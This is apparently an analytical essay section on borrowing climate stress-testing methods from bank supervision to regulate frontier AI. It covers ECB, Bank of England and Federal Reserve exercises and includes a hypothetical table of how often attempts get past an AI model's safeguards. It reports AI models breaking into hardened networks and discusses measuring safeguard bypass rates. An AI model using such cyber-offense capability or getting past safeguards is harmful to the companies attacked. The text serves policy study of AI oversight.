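### Whether scenarios can keep up

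The speed of AI progress is a serious objection to borrowing the climate format. The Bank of England's climate exercise took eleven months from launch to results, and the NGFS updates its long-term scenarios about every two years. AI models took eight months to go from first completing an attack on AISI's weakly defended network to repeatedly succeeding on its hardest one. In July, Bailey said that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that the models could be costly to use at scale. But by December, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a hardened network at a median cost that AISI put at $168 a run. An exercise launched in January with scenarios based on the models of the time would have been out of date before it finished.

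One reply is that scenarios can be short. The ECB used one-year scenarios for drought and flood alongside its 30-year paths. A British group of authorities and financial firms has published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, and firms can use them in their own tests. But a short scenario does not always make the exercise quick. The Federal Reserve's hurricane scenario covered a single year, and its results still came out the year after the pilot. To get results sooner, regulators would also have to collect less data and accept rougher answers.

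Scenario designers could also tie a scenario to a level of capability instead of a date. Climate modellers already do something similar in the NGFS tool for physical impacts, which assumes that most impacts depend on how warm the world is, not on the year it reaches that temperature. An AI scenario could likewise assume that an attacker can break into a hardened company network for a few hundred dollars, whichever model makes that possible. Faster AI progress would then bring the scenario closer without making it obsolete.

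Shared scenarios work less well for AI than for climate because the harm an AI capability does depends on when people get it. A model that finds thousands of software weaknesses is much more dangerous if attackers get it before defenders have fixed them. A scenario would have to specify how long a head start the defenders had, which AISI's capability tests don't measure.

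## What a test without a pass mark can change

A capital stress test can have a pass mark because money measures both a bank's losses and the capital that absorbs them. The harms AI might do have no such common unit, although a regulator could express much of the harm in dollars, since governments sometimes put a monetary value on deaths and injuries. A cyberattack, for example, can cost a company money, but it can also close a hospital or expose medical records. Safeguards are harder to express in dollars because they do not absorb losses the way capital does. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts to use a model for hacking. With 1,000 attempts a year, 50 get through, and with 100,000 attempts, 5,000 do. Nobody can say whether 95% is enough without knowing how many attempts there will be and how much damage each success does.

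A developer could instead hold money or insurance to compensate victims. That would restore a common unit for harms that money can repair, but it would not help with deaths, and the worst harms might exceed what any company could pay.

### The pass marks AI already has

Capability thresholds give AI developers a kind of pass mark. In December, for example, AISI judged that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models it tested. A threshold needs no common unit, because evaluators only have to decide whether a model can do a given thing. But while a capital shortfall shows how much more capital a bank needs, a test showing that a model can break into a hardened network does not show how much stronger the developer's safeguards need to be.

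The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to comply, but the payment itself doesn't protect anyone from the model. Restricting access to the market reduces the danger more directly, unless people have already downloaded the model and can run it themselves.

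Frontier AI therefore has thresholds and penalties, but no method for calculating how much protection a test result requires. This somewhat weakens the case for the climate comparison. An exploratory exercise would have to work alongside the existing thresholds, mainly by helping regulators and developers learn which safeguards are enough.

### What Microsoft took from bank stress tests

Judge's summary of her case study for Microsoft deals only with banking. It says that banks must run their own tests with their internal tools, besides taking part in the regulator's test, and that the regulator learns from the banks' own tests how good their risk management is. A test without a pass mark can therefore be informative about a firm even if nobody uses its loss figure.

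Microsoft (2025) drew lessons for AI from Judge's case study and seven others. It says that strict testing before release, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, gives strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where a system interacts with its surroundings in complex ways, regulators may use tests more to gain "actionable insights about risk" than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft also wants evaluators to specify exactly what they are measuring, follow common technical standards and explain how results should inform decisions.

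The description of bank stress testing in Microsoft's synthesis fits the climate exercises better than US capital tests, whose results normally set each bank's buffer. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it would benefit from rules under which test results seldom trigger enforcement. Its argument could still be right. The synthesis offers no evidence that insight alone changes what companies do, but the climate exercises provide some.

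### What the climate exercises changed

The Bank of England did not use its results to set capital requirements. In September 2025, more than three years after the results came out, the Bank's *Climate-scenario analysis and stress testing* said only that its Financial Policy Committee would continue to consider how to include climate risks in stress tests "where appropriate". Supervisors used the findings in their work with firms, but outsiders cannot easily trace the effects because the Bank published only system-wide results.

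The ECB followed up more forcefully. Its 2022 test had no pass mark but graded the banks. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022 Results* (2022) reports that one of the 104 banks scored green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red. According to the law firm Peters & Peters, the ECB then gave each large bank deadlines for managing its climate risks and imposed binding requirements on those that missed them, with penalties that grew with each day of delay.

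In November 2025 the ECB (2025) ordered the Spanish bank ABANCA to pay €187,650 because it had not properly assessed in time whether climate and environmental risks were material to its business. The Inquirer's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures* (2026) reports a €7.55 million penalty against Crédit Agricole for a similar failure. Crédit Agricole told AFP that the risk was immaterial for the group as a whole and that the detail the ECB wanted had required extensive work.

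The ECB penalised both banks for failing to do the analysis on time, not because their projected losses were too high. A supervisor can check for that failure without knowing how large climate losses will be. But the ECB was enforcing its wider expectations on climate risk, so the penalties cannot all be credited to the stress test.

The effect on lending is easier to measure. Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco (2025), in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, compared banks that took part in the ECB's test with banks that did not. For instance, if participants had cut lending to polluting industries by 8% while other banks cut it by 3%, the estimated effect of the test would be five percentage points. They found that participants did significantly reduce credit to these industries, especially to smaller borrowers. However, the test had the least effect on the banks with the most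 to learn, since only those that had performed best in it made significant cuts.

De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, used more than two million observations to study interest rates on new loans. On average, the link between a borrower's emissions and its interest rate barely changed after the test. But participating banks moved new lending away from their more polluting existing customers. They also charged new customers about 0.1 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in carbon intensity, or about €1,000 a year on a €1 million loan. Banks that took part in the most demanding module, which included loss projections, did not respond noticeably more than the others, so that module may have added little to the exercise's effect on lending.

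Both studies compare banks in the test with banks outside it, and in de Bandt and colleagues' study the outside banks were smaller. Other climate supervision of large banks in the same years could explain part of the difference in outcomes, although de Bandt and colleagues tried to control for it.

The best evidence that a test without a pass mark can change behaviour comes from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) examines. All 109 participating banks answered a 395-item questionnaire about how they would recover from a serious cyberattack. Supervisors checked 28 of the banks more closely, partly by making them restore systems from backups. The ECB published no individual results and promised that the test would not directly affect capital.

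Abidi and colleagues first estimated how much each bank would normally spend on cybersecurity, given its size and other characteristics. They classed a bank as a laggard if its 2020–21 spending, relative to that estimate, was in the bottom half. After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, laggards increased their spending by 81% relative to the other banks. The increase came mainly from laggards that supervisors questioned intensively. Laggards that received little attention showed no statistically significant change.

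Banks that had spent unusually little might have caught up anyway, though the study found no sign of this before the announcement. Higher spending also does not prove better security. The test did have consequences, because the ECB used each bank's results in its annual review, which can lead to higher capital requirements. Still, the difference between the two groups of laggards suggests that a questionnaire does little unless supervisors follow it up.

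### The Federal Reserve's withdrawal

American follow-up largely stopped. On 17 January 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it had left the NGFS, saying the network's work had expanded beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by the National Law Review, the Federal Reserve closed two internal climate committees that March.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators announced that they were dropping their climate guidance for large banks, saying that existing standards already required effective risk management (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management*, 2025). Vice chair Michelle Bowman said in a statement that this would direct resources to the areas most likely to cause material financial risk (Federal Reserve, 2025). Barr dissented, saying in his own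 statement that the decision contained "literally no evidence" to support reversing the guidance after only two years (Federal Reserve, 2025).

According to a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025), the Federal Reserve has run one climate pilot, with six banks. It has not announced another. After the financial crisis, Congress required capital stress tests by law, but the climate pilot depended on the Federal Reserve's willingness to run it. With only one round, nobody can tell whether the six banks have since fixed their data and models. European authorities, by contrast, finished consulting in September 2025 on guidelines to harmonise stress tests of environmental and social risks, according to the ECB.

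### Whether participants can shape the exercise

In *Horizons of Risk* (2025), the legal scholar Wishnick argues that the Federal Reserve's pilot copied too much from capital stress tests. The pilot relied on the largest banks for data, models and even one of the scenarios. These banks know more about their business than supervisors do, and they have reasons to look safe, since bad news invites scrutiny and can frighten investors. Wishnick expects them to choose mild scenarios and optimistic models.

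He also thinks the demand for precision was a mistake. Banks had to estimate the effects on every loan, so each scenario took substantial resources. After more than a year of preparation and a year of analysis, each bank had covered variations on only four scenarios, too few for such an uncertain subject. The resources required also made it hard to include regional banks, although a bank that lends mostly to local farms or energy companies may be more vulnerable than a national one.

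Wishnick also objects that the pilot tested only whether banks would stay sound. A bank can protect itself by no longer offering mortgages in places that flood. An insurer can leave a market, as Allstate did when it stopped selling new home policies in California. Households can therefore lose access to insurance and credit while every financial firm remains healthy. Wishnick would prefer cheaper, discussion-based exercises, run by the Federal Reserve itself, in which supervisors ask banks how they would react if an insurance market collapsed. The Federal Reserve already takes part in such exercises for cyberattacks.

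The pilot's results fit poorly with his prediction about mild scenarios. In the harshest versions, the disasters that banks chose raised the average default probability on commercial property loans more than six times as much as the hurricane that the Federal Reserve specified. The banks clearly did not pick an easy test, but the disasters struck different regions, so the comparison is little evidence of how honestly the banks built their models.

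*What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that banks have not substantially gamed capital stress tests. However, the recession hedges that Barr described show that some banks tried to game them. The case study attributes much of the tests' force to the independence of central banks.

A better reply to Wishnick is that supervisors can check the banks' work. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models. The Bank of England's staff did some of this when they reran general insurers' figures. His point about households also applies more to the American pilot than to exploratory exercises in general, because the British exercise estimated how many homes could become uninsured.

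### Who bears the risk

The main weakness of the climate comparison is that a bank estimates its own losses, while an AI developer would mostly estimate harm to other people. A bank that discovers a large climate risk has a reason to reduce it even if the test has no pass mark, because its shareholders would pay for the losses. A developer that discovers a large risk has less reason to reduce it, although lawsuits and lost customers may give it some.

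Banks do affect which climate scenario comes true, because they lend to the companies that produce emissions. INSPIRE's *Enhanced scenarios for climate stress-tests* gives the example of investors who doubt that governments will keep their promises on carbon prices and so continue to fund polluting companies cheaply. The gradual transition in the scenario may then fail for lack of investment. Large banks also do not bear all their own losses, since governments tend to rescue them. But a single bank has little influence on global warming, whereas a developer decides what its model can do, who can use it and which safeguards it has.

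In this respect, the ECB's cyber test is a closer parallel than its climate test. A bank with weak security can give attackers a way into other banks, and it bears only part of the resulting losses. Abidi and colleagues argue that banks therefore spend too little on security. An AI developer is in a similar position, though potentially much more of the harm would fall on others. If banks responded mainly when supervisors questioned them closely, developers would probably need at least as much follow-up, along with a legal duty to take part.

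### A hypothetical exercise with five developers

Imagine a regulator that gives five developers the same scenario. Over one year, criminals make 10,000 attempts to use a particular AI model to break into medium-sized companies. The model can break into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, and the companies have had three months to repair their software. The model's safeguards stay fixed throughout the year, like a bank's static balance sheet. All five developers examine the same model and estimate the same harm:

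| Developer | Attempts that get past the safeguards | Share of those that succeed | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | $1 million | $20 million |
| B | 5% | 10% | $2 million | $100 million |
| C | 5% | 20% | $2 million | $200 million |
| D | 10% | 20% | $2 million | $400 million |
| E | 20% | 25% | $2 million | $1 billion |

The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, a wider gap than the about tenfold difference between British banks' loss rates for the same borrower. The table shows that the gap arises because developer E, compared with developer A, expects ten times as many attempts to get past the safeguards, a success rate 2.5 times as high and twice the loss per success.

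The regulator can test the largest source of disagreement. Suppose independent testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards and 80 succeed, a rate of 8%. If every developer uses that rate and keeps its other assumptions, the estimates run from $80 million to $400 million, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest falls from 50 to 5. The developers would still disagree about how well companies defend themselves and what a break-in costs them. Developers are poorly placed to know either, so the regulator would next have to ask companies and their insurers.

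In a second round, the regulator could let the developers change the safeguards and could then ask where the attackers would go. If the attackers moved to another company's model or to one they could download, better safeguards on one model would prevent much less harm than the first round implied. The Bank of England learned something similar when it asked banks to consider what their competitors would do.

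The exercise would show that developer A had underestimated safeguard failures by a factor of four. The regulator could ask A to explain its methods and check whether A had made the same mistake with its own models. If the law allowed, the regulator could also penalise a developer that refused to do the analysis, as the ECB did with banks.

But the regulator could not treat the middle estimate of $200 million as a forecast, because the scenario assumes 10,000 attempts. The true figure could also lie outside the narrower range, since all five developers might be wrong about the cost of a break-in. Punishing developer E for the highest estimate would encourage everyone to submit lower ones next time. The regulator would need other grounds to restrict a model, such as the model crossing a capability threshold or its safeguards performing worse than its developer had promised.
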